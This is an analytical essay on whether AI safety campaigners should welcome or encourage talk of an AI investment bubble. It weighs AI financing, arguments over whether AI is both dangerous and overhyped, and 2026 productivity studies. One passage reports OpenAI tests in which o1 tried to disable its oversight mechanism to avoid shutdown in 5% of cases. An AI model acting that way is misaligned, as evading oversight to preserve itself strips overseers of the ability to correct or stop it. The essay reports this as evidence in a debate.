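# Should AI Safety Advocates Welcome or Encourage Talk of an AI Bubble?

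## What the bubble claim says and what safety advocates could do with it

People who say there is an AI bubble believe that investors have put more money into artificial intelligence than the technology will earn back. Economists, bankers and journalists have argued about this since soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. Safety advocates campaign to reduce catastrophic risks from advanced AI, and many of them want companies to slow the development of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. That development depends on investors' money, so a loss of confidence among investors might slow it.

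Suppose AI shares fall hard one day in December 2026, and a journalist asks a campaigner at one of these groups whether AI is a bubble. Saying yes would get the group into the story and might unsettle a few more investors, but it might also turn out to be wrong. Some readers would also take it to mean that AI doesn't really work, when the group has spent years telling legislators that AI may soon be alarmingly capable. Saying no would sound like defending the companies. "I don't know" is probably the honest answer, but the journalist is unlikely to print it.

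Safety advocates' own demands have little to do with share prices. They fear that people will lose control of very capable systems, or that someone will use them to build weapons. PauseAI, a campaign group founded in 2023, wants an international treaty to halt the training of the most powerful models. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, organised an open letter in March 2023 that asked AI laboratories to stop such training for at least six months. Other advocates ask for less, such as outside testing before release or a government power to block dangerous training runs.

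### Overpriced or overrated

A financial bubble is a state in which asset prices or investment exceed what later earnings can justify. Nolan (2025), in *AI isn't a bubble—but it's showing warning signs*, gives technology analyst Azeem Azhar's version, in which valuations drift away from the "realistic earnings power of the assets involved". Prices and spending also climb steeply in a healthy boom, and Azhar grants that the two look much alike, but in a boom earnings eventually catch up. The bubble claim is therefore about future earnings, and this year's accounts cannot settle it, since even a company that is growing very fast can be overpriced.

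Capability scepticism is the view that AI systems can do, or will soon do, much less than their makers say. People often conflate it with the claim that AI shares are overpriced. *When it all comes crashing down*, published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in December 2025, clearly does this when it argues that marketing hype vastly overrated what current AI could achieve and thereby created a bubble. AI shares would be overpriced if AI were nearly useless, but they can also be overpriced when AI is useful.

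In *When the Chips Are Down*, the economist Paul Krugman called AI remarkable but said the spending on it would pay off only if AI delivers large economic gains and the companies that moved first keep a large share of them, rather than losing them to rivals whose products are cheaper and almost as good. He had Chinese developers especially in mind. If good models become cheap and common, the investors who funded the early versions lose their money even though the technology succeeds.

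Nicolas Kayser-Bril, head of journalism at the research and advocacy organisation AlgorithmWatch, held the opposite pair of views in *Maybe there is no AI bubble* (2026). Kayser-Bril doubted that AI would ever recoup its costs as a consumer product, but suspected that the data centres would remain because governments that want AI for surveillance might bail the industry out.

The bubble claim can also be about what customers get for their money, which depends on more than what the models can do. According to Axios' *Revenge of the AI bubble*, Uber capped its employees' use of AI after they used up a year's budget for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, in four months. The consultancy Bain surveyed 951 large companies and found savings well below projections. "The technology worked. The value didn't arrive," Bain concluded. A campaigner who tells a journalist that "AI is a bubble" may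 mean any of these things, and most readers won't ask which.

### How AI development is paid for

A developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic has to secure chips and data centres long before customers pay for the models that run on them. It mostly rents them under multi-year contracts. Global Rift's *The AI Boom Has a Payback Problem, Not a Demand Problem* (2026) collects these figures. Reuters reported in September that Anthropic's draft prospectus disclosed at least $518 billion of computing commitments over about a decade, about 80% of them non-cancellable. Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 was about $33 billion. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has signed about $1.4 trillion of infrastructure commitments over eight years.

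Much of that capacity belongs to the hyperscalers, the largest cloud and data-centre owners, such as Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta. They pay for it first with profits from older businesses like advertising, online shopping and software. Charles Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026) puts their capital expenditure (spending on long-lived assets, here mostly data centres and chips) at more than $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. The four companies plan to spend $720–740 billion over the whole year. This is a lot even for them, since Fitzgerald put their combined free cash flow, the cash left after capital expenditure, at $62 billion over twelve months, down 70% in a year.

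So the hyperscalers borrow. The Bank of England estimates that they will sell more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, over twice the previous year's amount, and that their debts and off-balance-sheet commitments now exceed $4 trillion (Morningstar, *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat*, 2026). In a typical off-balance-sheet arrangement, a separate company borrows the money and builds the data centre, and the hyperscaler promises to lease it, so the loan does not appear as the hyperscaler's own debt. Other deals are circular. In the Bulletin's example, the chipmaker Nvidia agreed to invest $100 billion in OpenAI while OpenAI planned to buy more Nvidia chips.

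Developers also sell shares. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, the largest initial public offering in history. The previous record was the $75 billion raised in June by Elon Musk's SpaceX, which also develops AI, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*. In early December OpenAI, which was still private, was trying to raise $20 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. OpenAI had already lowered both figures, according to Faisal (2026) in *OpenAI Trails Its Own Q4 Revenue Target by 20% as GPT-6.2 Stumbles*.

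Investor confidence matters at each of these points. If a company's share price halves, selling the same stake brings in half the money. Lenders who expect lower AI revenues demand higher interest or lend to someone else. A data-centre owner that cannot borrow builds less, and the developers who planned to rent from it have less computing power for training. Lower expectations alone can do this damage, even before revenue falls. The Bank of England, quoted by Morningstar, warns that these commitments could come under strain "if expectations around future AI revenues were revised down".

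This happened to CoreWeave, a company that buys AI chips and rents them out, in October 2026, when its shares tumbled and the price of insuring its debt against default surged (Ma, 2026, *'How many canaries have we killed in the coal mine?'*). But companies vary widely in how much they rely on outside funding. Microsoft's free cash flow was $18.6 billion in the third quarter, and Anthropic's operations brought in more cash than they used in the first half of the year, according to Global Rift. *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026) reports that OpenAI had an operating loss of $13.5 billion in its latest quarter. A sudden loss of confidence would probably hurt OpenAI and CoreWeave long before it hurt Microsoft.

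Here, a crash means a large, fast fall in both the value of AI-related shares and the funding available to AI companies. The funding condition matters because in 2026 share prices fell across the market, yet Anthropic still completed the largest sale of new shares ever. Its shares closed 17% above their offer price on a day when US share indexes hit seven-month lows, according to *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026).

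### The argument in late 2026

Axios divides the debate into three phases. At first, sceptics doubted that AI could reliably automate work. Then agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves, made those doubts look outdated, and companies rushed to use AI everywhere. The current doubts are about cost. On a Friday in June 2026, the Nasdaq fell 4.2%, its worst day in more than a year, and an index of semiconductor shares fell 10.3%, its worst day in more than six years. One cause was that the chipmaker Broadcom had not raised its longer-term forecast, despite reporting very rapid growth in AI sales.

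Good news has disappointed investors several times since. In September, CBS News published *The AI bubble is leaking air, some economists say. Should investors worry?* In October, Alphabet announced that its cloud revenue had more than doubled. But its total revenue and earnings missed forecasts, and its shares lost almost 13% in their worst day ever, according to Chittum (2026), in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*. By late November, the S&P 500 and the Nasdaq were heading for their worst November since 2008. Reuters, in *Wall Street ends higher as battered AI stocks gain in volatile week* (2026), attributed this partly to high interest rates and partly to fear of tougher AI regulation after the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections.

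On the evening of 3 December, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue had stayed at about $50 billion for two months, nearly 20% below its internal target. The next day the Nasdaq fell 2.4% and Nvidia 7.8%, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026). Nvidia also had other problems, including a Senate hearing on 3 December on the diversion of its chips. "Annualised revenue" is also a less firm figure than it sounds. Landymore explains that OpenAI calculates it by adding a projection of customers' future usage to its subscription income.

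Anthropic's figures suggest the opposite. Its revenue rose from $4.6 billion in all of 2025 to almost $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, Global Rift reports, and investors valued it at about $1.76 trillion at the end of its first day of trading. Its operating loss for the first half of the year was $693 million. Its net loss was $80.7 billion, but $72.4 billion of that was an accounting charge that grows as the company becomes more valuable.

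Several prominent investors call this a bubble. Ruchir Sharma, chairman of Rockefeller International, argued in *Foreign Affairs* in October that AI shows four excesses at once, in valuation, ownership, investment and borrowing, and that rising long-term interest rates could end the boom. He does not doubt that the technology has real value. Huxiu's *谁会刺破AI泡沫？* (2026) summarises Sharma's essay in Chinese and adds that Ray Dalio, founder of the hedge fund Bridgewater, sees a typical bubble close to bursting. Ma reports a calculation by the research firm Gartner that owners of AI data centres need $8.5 trillion of revenue in total through 2030 to cover their spending, their financing costs and a 12% return. For comparison, OpenAI and Anthropic together had annualised sales of a little under $120 billion this autumn, though data-centre owners also have other customers.

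On the other side, Dan Greenhaus, a strategist at Solus Alternative Asset Management, pointed out to CNBC that for three years people had taken every sign of weakness as the end, and each time the market had gone on to new highs. He still did not expect AI companies to be able to finance themselves indefinitely as interest rates rose. Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, told analysts in October that "we still have demand that exceeds supply". Hood has an obvious interest in saying so, but the company's cloud business did grow by 48%. In November 2025, Azhar judged that AI was in a boom and not yet a bubble, because only one of five indicators was in the danger zone. That verdict offers little guidance now, because in the year since, AI revenue has grown and the hyperscalers' cash flow has shrunk, both very quickly.

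Most of these people agree that customers want AI but disagree about whether it will earn enough, soon enough, to repay what companies have spent on it. *Drops for Nvidia and other AI stocks erase Wall Street's gain* (Associated Press, 2026) described investors' main worry in December in much the same terms.

### What the campaigner could do

The bubble narrative is the public story that AI investment is a bubble that will burst. Safety advocates can take several attitudes to it, one of which involves overhype critics, AI industry critics whose central claim is that AI's abilities or value are overstated. These critics sometimes accuse safety advocates of criti-hype, criticism that spreads an industry's inflated claims about its product by repeating them.

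| Stance | What it involves | What the campaigner might tell the journalist |
|---|---|---|
| Welcoming | Regarding bubble talk or a crash as good news, without acting to bring it about | Nothing; the opinion stays private |
| Encouraging | Speaking or acting so as to spread the bubble narrative | "These companies will never earn this money back." |
| Allying with overhype critics | Campaigning jointly with them on some shared aim | "We and the critics both want this data centre stopped." |
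| Neutrality | Taking no public position on whether AI investment is a bubble | "I don't forecast markets. I worry about what these models can do." |
| Preparing for a crash | Planning what to propose, and how to keep working, if one comes | "If money gets tight, safety teams shouldn't be the first to go." |

Advocates cannot both stay neutral and encourage bubble talk, but the stances otherwise combine fairly freely. A campaigner can hope for a crash, say nothing about it in public, and have a draft bill ready for the week after. Another can dread a crash because of what it would do to people's savings, and prepare for it more carefully for that reason. Advocates can also ally with critics of AI hype without adopting the bubble narrative. Kayser-Bril, for example, doubts AI's commercial value but also doubts that there is a bubble to burst.

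The Bank of England, though not a campaign group, shows that it is possible to prepare for an AI crash without welcoming one. In its *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published in November, the Bank calls the financing of AI "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and warns that trouble in one part of the financial system could spread to others. It also says that recent incidents have shown how hard it is to align and control AI agents. Andrew Bailey, the Bank's governor, had already warned by the start of October that the AI boom could bring market shocks, as Dina (2026) reports in *‘Not everybody always wins’*.

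In practice, welcoming and encouraging are hard to separate for anyone whom journalists quote. Ron Hetrick, a labour economist, told the Bulletin that "it would be a wonderful thing the faster this thing goes". He was welcoming a crash, but once his remark appeared in an article about the coming crash, it also helped to spread the story. The article credits the Future of Life Institute for its support, which does not show that the Institute shares Hetrick's view, though a hostile reader could easily conclude that it does. Like Hetrick, the campaigner on the telephone who tells the journalist that a crash would be good news is already encouraging the bubble narrative.

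## Whether AI can be both dangerous and overhyped

A campaigner who calls AI a bubble one week and a threat to humanity the next will soon hear that it can't be both. If AI is powerful enough to threaten people, it ought to be worth a great deal of money, and if it isn't worth the money, it is presumably too feeble to threaten anyone. Spelled out, the charge runs as follows:

1. If AI is a bubble, then it is overhyped.
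2. If AI is overhyped, then it can do, or will soon do, much less than its makers say.
3. A technology that can do so much less than its makers say is not dangerous.
4. So people who believe that AI is a bubble should stop calling it dangerous.

The argument uses "overhyped" in two senses. In premise 1 it can only mean that investors expect too much money from AI, since that is all a financial bubble involves. In premise 2 it means that people expect too much of the technology itself. Each premise is true in its own sense, but they can't be combined because the senses differ. Premise 3 is also doubtful, because an overrated technology can still do a lot of damage. Several critics of the AI industry made that point in December 2024, after a journalist in effect told them to choose between calling AI overhyped and calling it dangerous.

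### "Fake and sucks" or "real and dangerous"

The journalist was Casey Newton, who had just attended a conference in Berkeley where many speakers worried about AI's risks. In Platformer's *The phony comforts of AI skepticism*, Newton sorted critics of AI into two camps. Outsiders who write newsletters and social media posts tend to think AI "is fake and sucks". People who work on AI directly are more likely to think it is "real and dangerous", and Newton agreed with them. He thought the outsiders focused on what AI does badly and overlooked the progress engineers were making in extending what it can do.

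Newton defined "real" as "a genuine innovation that will likely sustain a large and profitable industry". This makes commercial success part of the test of whether the technology works, so an AI that transformed medicine but bankrupted its developers would fail. His evidence also mixed business with ability. ChatGPT's 300 million weekly users and the industry's planned quarter-trillion dollars of spending mainly reflected the business, while software that detects tuberculosis from a patient's voice more directly showed ability. As evidence of danger, he cited OpenAI's tests of its model o1. When testers gave o1 information suggesting that pursuing its goal would get it shut down, it tried to disable the oversight mechanism in 5% of cases.

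In *Hard-forked! Casey Newton’s distorted portrait of Gary Marcus and AI skepticism*, the psychologist Gary Marcus called the choice between seeing AI as dangerous and seeing it as overhyped a false dichotomy. A stupid AI can still produce propaganda and deepfakes, and one that makes things up can still help to aim a weapon. Marcus doubted that developers could reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at nearly any intellectual task, just by making their models bigger. He also doubted the business model, but he thought the existing tools were already dangerous.

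In *Weighing in on Casey Newton's "AI is fake and sucks" debate*, Dave Karpf argued that AI is dangerous because it doesn't work as advertised. His example was ShotSpotter, a system of microphones that locates gunfire for the police. In 2012, people debating it mostly worried about privacy and assumed that it worked. By 2024 an audit had found that it wasted New York officers' time, and Karpf says that police departments using it harassed many Black people and tried to put some of them in jail. The product did harm because governments believed the sales pitch, whereas a failure in the laboratory would have hurt only its investors.

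Others gave similar answers. Paris Marx, in Disconnect's *Dismissing critics has “real and dangerous” consequences*, wrote that AI can "both suck and be dangerous", and Andrew Stiefel, in *Weighing in on AI Hype and Risk*, thought most of the sceptics being criticised would accept both of Newton's descriptions. According to Willison (2024), Benjamin Riley counted at least nine groups of AI sceptics where Newton had seen one. Newton responded in Platformer's *What I learned from the “AI is fake and sucks” debate* but, according to Karpf, he still thought his division was fair.

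The critics were right that someone can belong to both of Newton's camps. But their replies only partly help safety advocates, because the dangers the critics list come from unreliable machines, such as a faulty gunshot detector that sends the police after an innocent person. The dangers that concern safety advocates, such as AI escaping human control or designing a virus, require AI that is very good at some things, so an advocate who repeats Karpf's defence unchanged is defending a different worry.

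*Deflating "Hype" Won't Save Us*, by Hagen Blix and Glimmer, argues that critics of AI should spend less time exposing exaggeration. They point out that calling a tool hype is a technical claim that it can't do what its seller promises, and many of AI's harms don't depend on whether it can. When the US State Department uses AI to scan social media for visas to revoke, the AI's mistakes frighten even more people into silence, which suits a government that wants them silent. Employers can likewise use mediocre AI to hold down wages, much as cheap furniture won its market without being durable. Blix and Glimmer say they have no use for words that "warn investors that they might be making bad investments".

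That last remark applies to safety advocates too. Someone who wants to prevent an AI-assisted pandemic gains little by proving that a chip company's shares are overpriced, unless the proof also slows AI development. But Blix and Glimmer disagree sharply with most safety advocates about how much AI can do, and they dismiss talk of models scheming or having goals as misinformation.

*AI Doomer Doublethink*, a post on the blog Internet of Bugs, also accuses safety advocates of "doublethink", but for a different reason. It argues that the case for banning superintelligence, meaning AI that is better than any human at every intellectual task, turns into a case for building it. On this argument, no one could enforce a ban everywhere or verify compliance, and only another superintelligence could defend people against a hostile one, so "our side" must build it first, and the companies that were supposed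 to be the villains become the heroes. Companies do argue this way, but advocates don't have to. Someone who thinks nobody can control a superintelligence has no reason to expect protection from a friendly country's version, and groups such as PauseAI want a treaty because they think governments can enforce one. The accusation is about whether a ban could work, which has no bearing on whether AI can be both dangerous and overpriced.

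### Four things that "overhyped" can mean

Much of the quarrel came from people attacking or defending different claims under one word. There are at least four.

| Claim | Can AI still be dangerous if the claim is true? |
|---|---|
| Prices are too high | Yes. The claim is about who earns money from AI. |
| Makers overstate what AI can do now | Yes, except where a danger depends on an ability that AI doesn't yet have. |
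| Makers overstate what AI will be able to do | Not in the way safety advocates fear, if AI will always be too weak for it. |
| Makers expect powerful AI too early | Yes, but the danger comes later. |

The claim that today's chatbots are useless contradicts the warning that they already help amateurs make weapons. It doesn't contradict most warnings about losing control of AI, which concern systems that nobody has built yet. AI can also be overhyped in the sense that its makers promise too much. Karpf doesn't believe Sam Altman's prediction that OpenAI will build something that can "solve all of physics", but an AI could fall far short of that and still be good enough at biology to worry a health ministry.

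A real contradiction can occur over the claim about future abilities. Marx calls AGI "little more than a sci-fi dream", and a person who is sure of that can't also fear superintelligence. But few people have good grounds to be that sure. Marcus would bet heavily that large language models, the text-trained models behind chatbots, are approaching their limits, yet he "wouldn't bet the entire species on it". He argues that even a 5% chance that he is wrong is reason enough to start preparing now. So someone can be sceptical about AI's capabilities and still support strict regulation, provided they accept that they might be wrong and think the possible harm is very large.

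Disagreement about when AGI will arrive matters much more to investors than to safety advocates. Marcus expects AGI to arrive, "just not soon", but wants governments to start on a global treaty now because treaties tend to take a decade. If investors want a 12% annual return, the figure in Gartner's calculation, a dollar of profit earned in five years is worth about 57 cents today, and one earned in fifteen years is worth about 18 cents. Pushing AGI back by ten years would therefore cut the value of the same profits by about two-thirds. The delay would give the rest of the world ten more years to prepare, but AGI would be just as dangerous when it came.

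### How a technology can succeed while its investors lose

Krugman's warning about cheaper rivals applies even if the most dramatic predictions about AI come true. Suppose three companies together spend $900 billion on training models and building data centres, and the equipment lasts five years. The AI then does work worth $1 trillion a year to customers and costs $100 billion a year to run.

If the companies could charge $400 billion a year in total, customers would still be delighted and investors would do well. But the three products are almost the same, so each company can win customers by cutting its price. The $900 billion is already spent, and charging anything above the running cost earns more than leaving a data centre idle. Suppose competition pushes their total revenue down to $130 billion a year.

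| Over five years, in billions of dollars | If prices hold | If competition cuts prices |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the AI's work to customers | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| What customers pay | 2,000 | 650 |
| Customers' gain | 3,000 | 4,350 |
| Running costs | 500 | 500 |
| Cost of building it all | 900 | 900 |
| Investors' profit or loss | +600 | −750 |

To break even, the investors need customers to pay them 28% of what the AI is worth to those customers. Under competition, customers pay only 13%, so the investors lose money. Society is $3.6 trillion better off in either case, and the AI has the same abilities. If some of those abilities are dangerous, they are just as dangerous when the investors lose money, and perhaps more so, since cheap AI reaches more people. Newton had this worry about free models that anyone could download to a laptop.

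The example works because no company has a lasting advantage. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, expects one company to do far better. In the London Institute for Mathematical Sciences' *AI's double bubble trouble*, he argues that a company whose AI exceeded the sum of human knowledge would be worth more than any in history, and that the people putting up the money "are not stupid". He may be right about that company, but the outcome for shareholders in the others depends on whether there is one winner or several companies selling much the same thing.

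Investors have lost money on successful technologies. Britons who bought railway shares near the peak of the 1840s mania lost heavily, but the country kept its railways. *The A.I. Bubble is going to burst*, a blog post, makes the same point about American railroads and the internet. In the dot-com boom of the late 1990s, the equipment makers Lucent and Nortel lent billions to new network operators, who spent the loans on the two companies' equipment before they had enough paying customers. Derek Thompson writes that the makers counted these sales as revenue until the operators defaulted and much of the fibre-optic cable lay unused. Global Crossing, which built telecoms networks, went bankrupt, but people kept using the internet, and it became far more important than at the height of the boom.

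Cables and railway lines stay useful for decades, whereas AI chips go out of date within a few years, so an AI crash might leave less behind. That would make the crash worse for investors, but people would still know how to train the models.

### Whether a bubble would show that language models are a dead end

Some people who take AI risk seriously reason in the opposite direction, from the bubble to the technology. They say that if large language models were a quick path to AGI, the companies building them would earn enormous profits and there would be no bubble. A bubble would therefore mean that language models are not a quick path to AGI. The logic is valid, but some people who argue this way also accept that AI might transform the economy without its developers capturing the value, because rivals can run a free model that is only months behind and charge less. That undermines the first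 premise, because there would then be a bubble due to the difficulty of charging for AI, regardless of how capable the AI is.

AGI could be so valuable that investors would need only a tiny share of its value to break even. If the AI in the example were worth $20 trillion a year instead of $1 trillion, they would need 1.4%. But developers might not capture even that much, because competing companies don't set prices by what a product is worth to the buyer. Water, for example, is worth more than almost anything else but costs very little. Developers could keep prices high if there weren't enough data centres to meet demand. Microsoft's Amy Hood reported such a shortage in October, and AGI would probably cause one, at least for a while. So a bubble is less likely if AGI is near, but still possible.

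Timing also weakens the inference. A company that has to repay its loans in 2028 can go bankrupt even if AGI arrives in 2031, and a rise in interest rates could burst a bubble without anyone learning anything new about the models.

So a bubble would be some evidence against AGI from language models, but far from proof. Suppose someone gives a 30% chance that language models will lead to AGI within ten years, and thinks a bubble is 40% likely if they will and 70% likely if they won't. On learning for certain that there is a bubble, this person should lower their estimate to about 20%, since (0.3 × 0.4) / (0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.7) ≈ 0.20. That is a meaningful drop, but hardly a reason to stop worrying about AGI, even if many members of the public would take a crash as proof that the whole idea was hype.

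### What people hear when someone says "bubble"

Listeners may not notice that calling AI both dangerous and overhyped is consistent. *No, AI Is Not a Bubble* (Miessler, 2025) describes a misunderstanding over the word "bubble". One person says that AI is a bubble, and another objects that a bubble is hype that gets proven wrong and dies. The first replies that it only means overinflated, like the dot-com boom, and "we still have the internet don't we?" The objection was reasonable because both meanings are common, and the first person explained which one they meant only after being challenged.

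Some investors use "bubble" almost as a compliment. "I think it is a bubble, but bubbles are good for innovation," the investor Steve Jang told Fortune (2025), adding that technology needs bubbles to attract talent and money. Thompson notes that even OpenAI's chairman has called AI a bubble, presumably without meaning that ChatGPT is useless.

Political writers often discuss the AI bubble in ways that give readers good reason to take "it's a bubble" as an answer to "it's dangerous". Transformer's *The left is missing out on AI* describes how the writer Cory Doctorow combines talk of the bubble with the claim that AI is "just a word guessing program", a view that has spread widely among left-wing intellectuals. The LPE Project, a network of legal scholars, goes further and treats the bubble and the danger as competing concerns. It published an argument that the coming crisis will result from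 people overestimating AI, and that Silicon Valley's science-fiction prophecies are distracting policymakers from it.

The word-guessing claim is partly true, which is probably why it lasts. One stage of training does teach a model to predict the next piece of text. But The Argument's *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"* (2026) explains that this stage produces a model nothing like the ones people use today, which go through further training. Even a complete description of how a model learned wouldn't show what it can do.

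Ed Zitron, probably the best-known promoter of the bubble narrative, makes most of the four claims together. "I do not think this is a real industry," he has written, as quoted in a profile excerpted by Longreads (2025). In The Argument's *AI's biggest critic has lost the plot*, Kelsey Piper writes that he first argued in March 2024 that AI was a bubble. She complains that he doubts whether AI has any uses, whether the uses have economic value, whether the revenue is real and whether companies will ever build the data centres. She says he makes "too many impossibility assertions to actually sort them by plausibility", in a passage quoted in Pixel Envy's *Ed Zitron Is Not an A.I. Skeptic*.

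Some of those doubts have held up much worse than others. Zitron described the technology industry as a dying ecosystem that was pushing AI into everything out of desperation, citing Google and Microsoft as examples. Dan Luu checked this claim against the companies' financial results in *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record*. Revenue at Alphabet, Google's parent company, grew 23% in the first half of 2026 and profit grew 30%, while Microsoft's revenue and profit grew 18% and 19%. Neither company appears to be dying, but both have old and very profitable businesses, so their results don't show that AI spending will pay off. A more careful critic could have doubted the spending without predicting Google's decline.

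None of this measures how often ordinary listeners confuse the two meanings. But it suggests that a campaigner who says only "AI is a bubble" leaves the audience to choose between them, and that much of what the audience has already read will push it towards "it doesn't work". Anton Leicht avoids this ambiguity in *Bubble Politics* by saying both that "dumb money" has poured into AI and that it is foolish to dismiss AI as only a bubble, though this is harder to fit into a headline.

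### Capability scepticism and the evidence from 2026

A set of beliefs can also be consistent and still be false. Advocates who encourage talk of a bubble will often be arguing alongside people who think AI can't do much, so it matters whether those people are right.

AI's progress in mathematics over the past year has weakened some skeptics' claims about its limits. In December 2024, Marcus listed mathematical reasoning among the weaknesses that nobody had "remotely robustly solved". By November 2026, Longreads was recommending Rivka Galchen's *New Yorker* article *The Year Math Changed Forever*, on how AI "is solving problems that stumped the field for decades". Marcus's complaint was about reliability, though, and a model that proves a hard theorem can still fail at something easy. But Doctorow's phrase "spicy autocomplete" is no longer much of a guide to AI's limits.

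Sceptics and safety advocates agree more about security than they seem to. Internet of Bugs, which ridicules fears of superintelligence, lists insecure AI agents among the harms that deserve attention now. The Bank of England, which has no stake in that dispute, also worries about controlling such agents. Newton cited Amazon's security chief, who saw attempted attacks rise from about 100 million a day to 750 million over six or seven months in 2024. Owners' difficulty controlling their agents is stronger evidence against the view that AI is too weak to be dangerous, because simple programs can produce attempted attacks in bulk.

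The evidence from software is much richer and gives the sceptics more support. For a long time, their favourite study was a 2025 experiment by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. Sixteen experienced programmers worked on their own open-source projects, and METR chose at random which tasks they could use AI for. The tasks took 19% longer with AI.

METR began a larger experiment in August 2025, with ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports that more and more programmers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those who did take part said they held back some tasks for the same reason, and one finished none of the tasks on which AI was forbidden. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged participation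 too.

The raw results, though unreliable, suggest that AI sped programmers up, whereas the 2025 study found that it slowed them down. METR (2026) reports that tasks took 18% less time with AI for the returning programmers and 4% less for the new recruits. Both ranges of uncertainty include zero, with the returning group's running from 38% less time to 9% more. METR thinks AI was probably helping more than these numbers suggest, since the keenest users had stayed away, but calls its data "only very weak evidence" for how much more. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of the research, says that the follow-up left the original group's estimate "essentially unchanged", which is hard to reconcile with a change from 19% more time to 18% less. METR no longer stands behind the 2025 figure as a description of current AI.

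Larger studies avoid the problem of unwilling volunteers by observing people at work. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) followed tens of thousands of Microsoft engineers as they got access to Claude Code and GitHub's Copilot CLI, two agents that can carry out programming tasks semi-autonomously. Engineers who adopted them completed about 24% more pull requests (bundles of code changes that colleagues review and accept) than they otherwise would have, and the effect lasted throughout the four-month study. The researchers work for Microsoft, which owns GitHub, but they caution that a pull request isn't the same as the value it delivers. The engineers already had older AI tools, so the 24% comes on top of whatever those contributed.

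Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, found almost the same increase outside Microsoft. They used records of about 700,000 workers at some 700 firms to compare firms that adopted AI early with firms that adopted it later or not at all. After a firm took up coding agents, its programmers wrote 30% more lines of code and submitted 23% more pull requests. But Chen and Stratton found no significant increase in the number of finished pieces of work the firms put into use, and their estimates rule out a gain of more than 12%. The extra code was piling up in review, where colleagues took longer, left more comments and sent more of it back. The firms didn't employ significantly fewer people either.

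The analytics company Faros AI, whose data *Vibe Coding* summarises, found a similar pattern among 22,000 developers. Individuals got more done, but review times, bugs and incidents all grew several times faster than their output. This would also help explain why the companies in Bain's survey saved less than they had projected.

The sceptics have good evidence that AI has delivered less to businesses than its makers promised, at least up to the spring of 2026, when the data from Chen and Stratton and from the Microsoft study end. This is a reason to doubt revenue forecasts, and therefore prices, but it is weak evidence that the models can't do much, because in these studies the models did a lot of work and the firms struggled to make use of it.

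The models have also improved since. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot from November in which people had eight hours to make a program for training AI models run faster, with help from one of two Claude models. Those with the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved with Opus 4.6 in the full eight. The pilot covered one task and didn't compare working with AI to working without it. Earlier in the year, Internet of Bugs had cited coding agents' botched attempt at a C compiler, a basic programming tool, as a sign that AI couldn't improve the code behind its own intelligence. Speeding up a training program is a small part of that work, though people were still in charge of it in the pilot.

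Better models won't necessarily fix the firms' problem, because producing code faster only lengthens the queue for review. Companies review code to protect their customers and keep their products working, but someone who wants a program to break into a hospital's network doesn't need a colleague's approval.

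## Whether bubble talk can slow frontier AI development

A campaigner can call AI both dangerous and overpriced without contradiction, but has little reason to call it overpriced unless that slows the companies down. For it to do so, several things have to happen in turn:

1. Safety advocates tell the public that AI is a bubble.
2. Investors or politicians hear them and change their minds.
3. AI companies have to pay more for capital.
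4. The companies spend less on chips, data centres and researchers.
5. Frontier models improve more slowly.
6. People use the extra time to make AI safer.

The effect of bubble talk on AI development can shrink at every step. If investors ignore a campaigner's warnings, or AI companies keep spending anyway, how well people would have used the extra time doesn't matter.

### Whether investors listen to campaigners

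Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, thinks talk can deter investment. On the podcast No Priors in January 2026, he complained about "very well-respected people who have painted a doomer narrative" (Windows Central, *NVIDIA CEO says the AI "doomer narrative" blocks investments*). He said that when 90% of the messaging is about the end of the world, "we're scaring people from making the investments in AI" that would make it safer and more useful (Slashdot, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Says AI Doomerism Has 'Done a Lot of Damage'*, 2026).

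One commenter on the forum LessWrong welcomed the complaint as a sign that investment was a point of leverage, and wondered whether activists should contact every outlet that had covered Huang's remarks and try to draw him into a public debate. Other suggestions targeted funding more directly, such as bond funds that avoid data centres, or a nonprofit chatbot that people could use without paying for AI research.

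Huang's complaint is weak evidence for any of this. He sells chips and would like critics to be quieter, and his published remarks don't name an investor who stayed away. The hyperscalers' spending has soared despite the warnings. It might have grown even faster without them, but any effect on investors is hard to see. Huang was also complaining about talk of catastrophe, not about talk of a bubble. He separately called the AI bubble a myth on the same podcast. By September he was calling other AI leaders "irresponsible" and putting the chance of an AI doomsday at 0%, according to *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’* (Hong, 2026).

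Bubble talk from campaigners probably influences investors less than Huang fears. Investors have already heard the bubble claim from Ruchir Sharma and Ray Dalio, who know far more about markets than a safety group does. They also know that the safety group wants AI companies to have less money. If a campaigner persuades someone to sell, another investor who disagrees can buy the shares at a slightly lower price. The December sell-off, by contrast, followed news about OpenAI's revenue.

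Bubble talk may worry lenders more easily than shareholders. A shareholder gains a lot if AI does very well, but a lender can earn only interest and could lose most of the loan, so lenders focus more on what could go wrong. This matters more now that so much data centre construction depends on debt. But people who lend billions to a data centre usually read its contracts, and a campaigner's opinion adds little to what they learn from them.

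Politicians could also make capital more expensive, for instance by telling banks to hold larger reserves against data-centre loans. They would be more likely to do this on the advice of a central bank than of a group that campaigns against superintelligence.

### The sell-off of 14 September 2026

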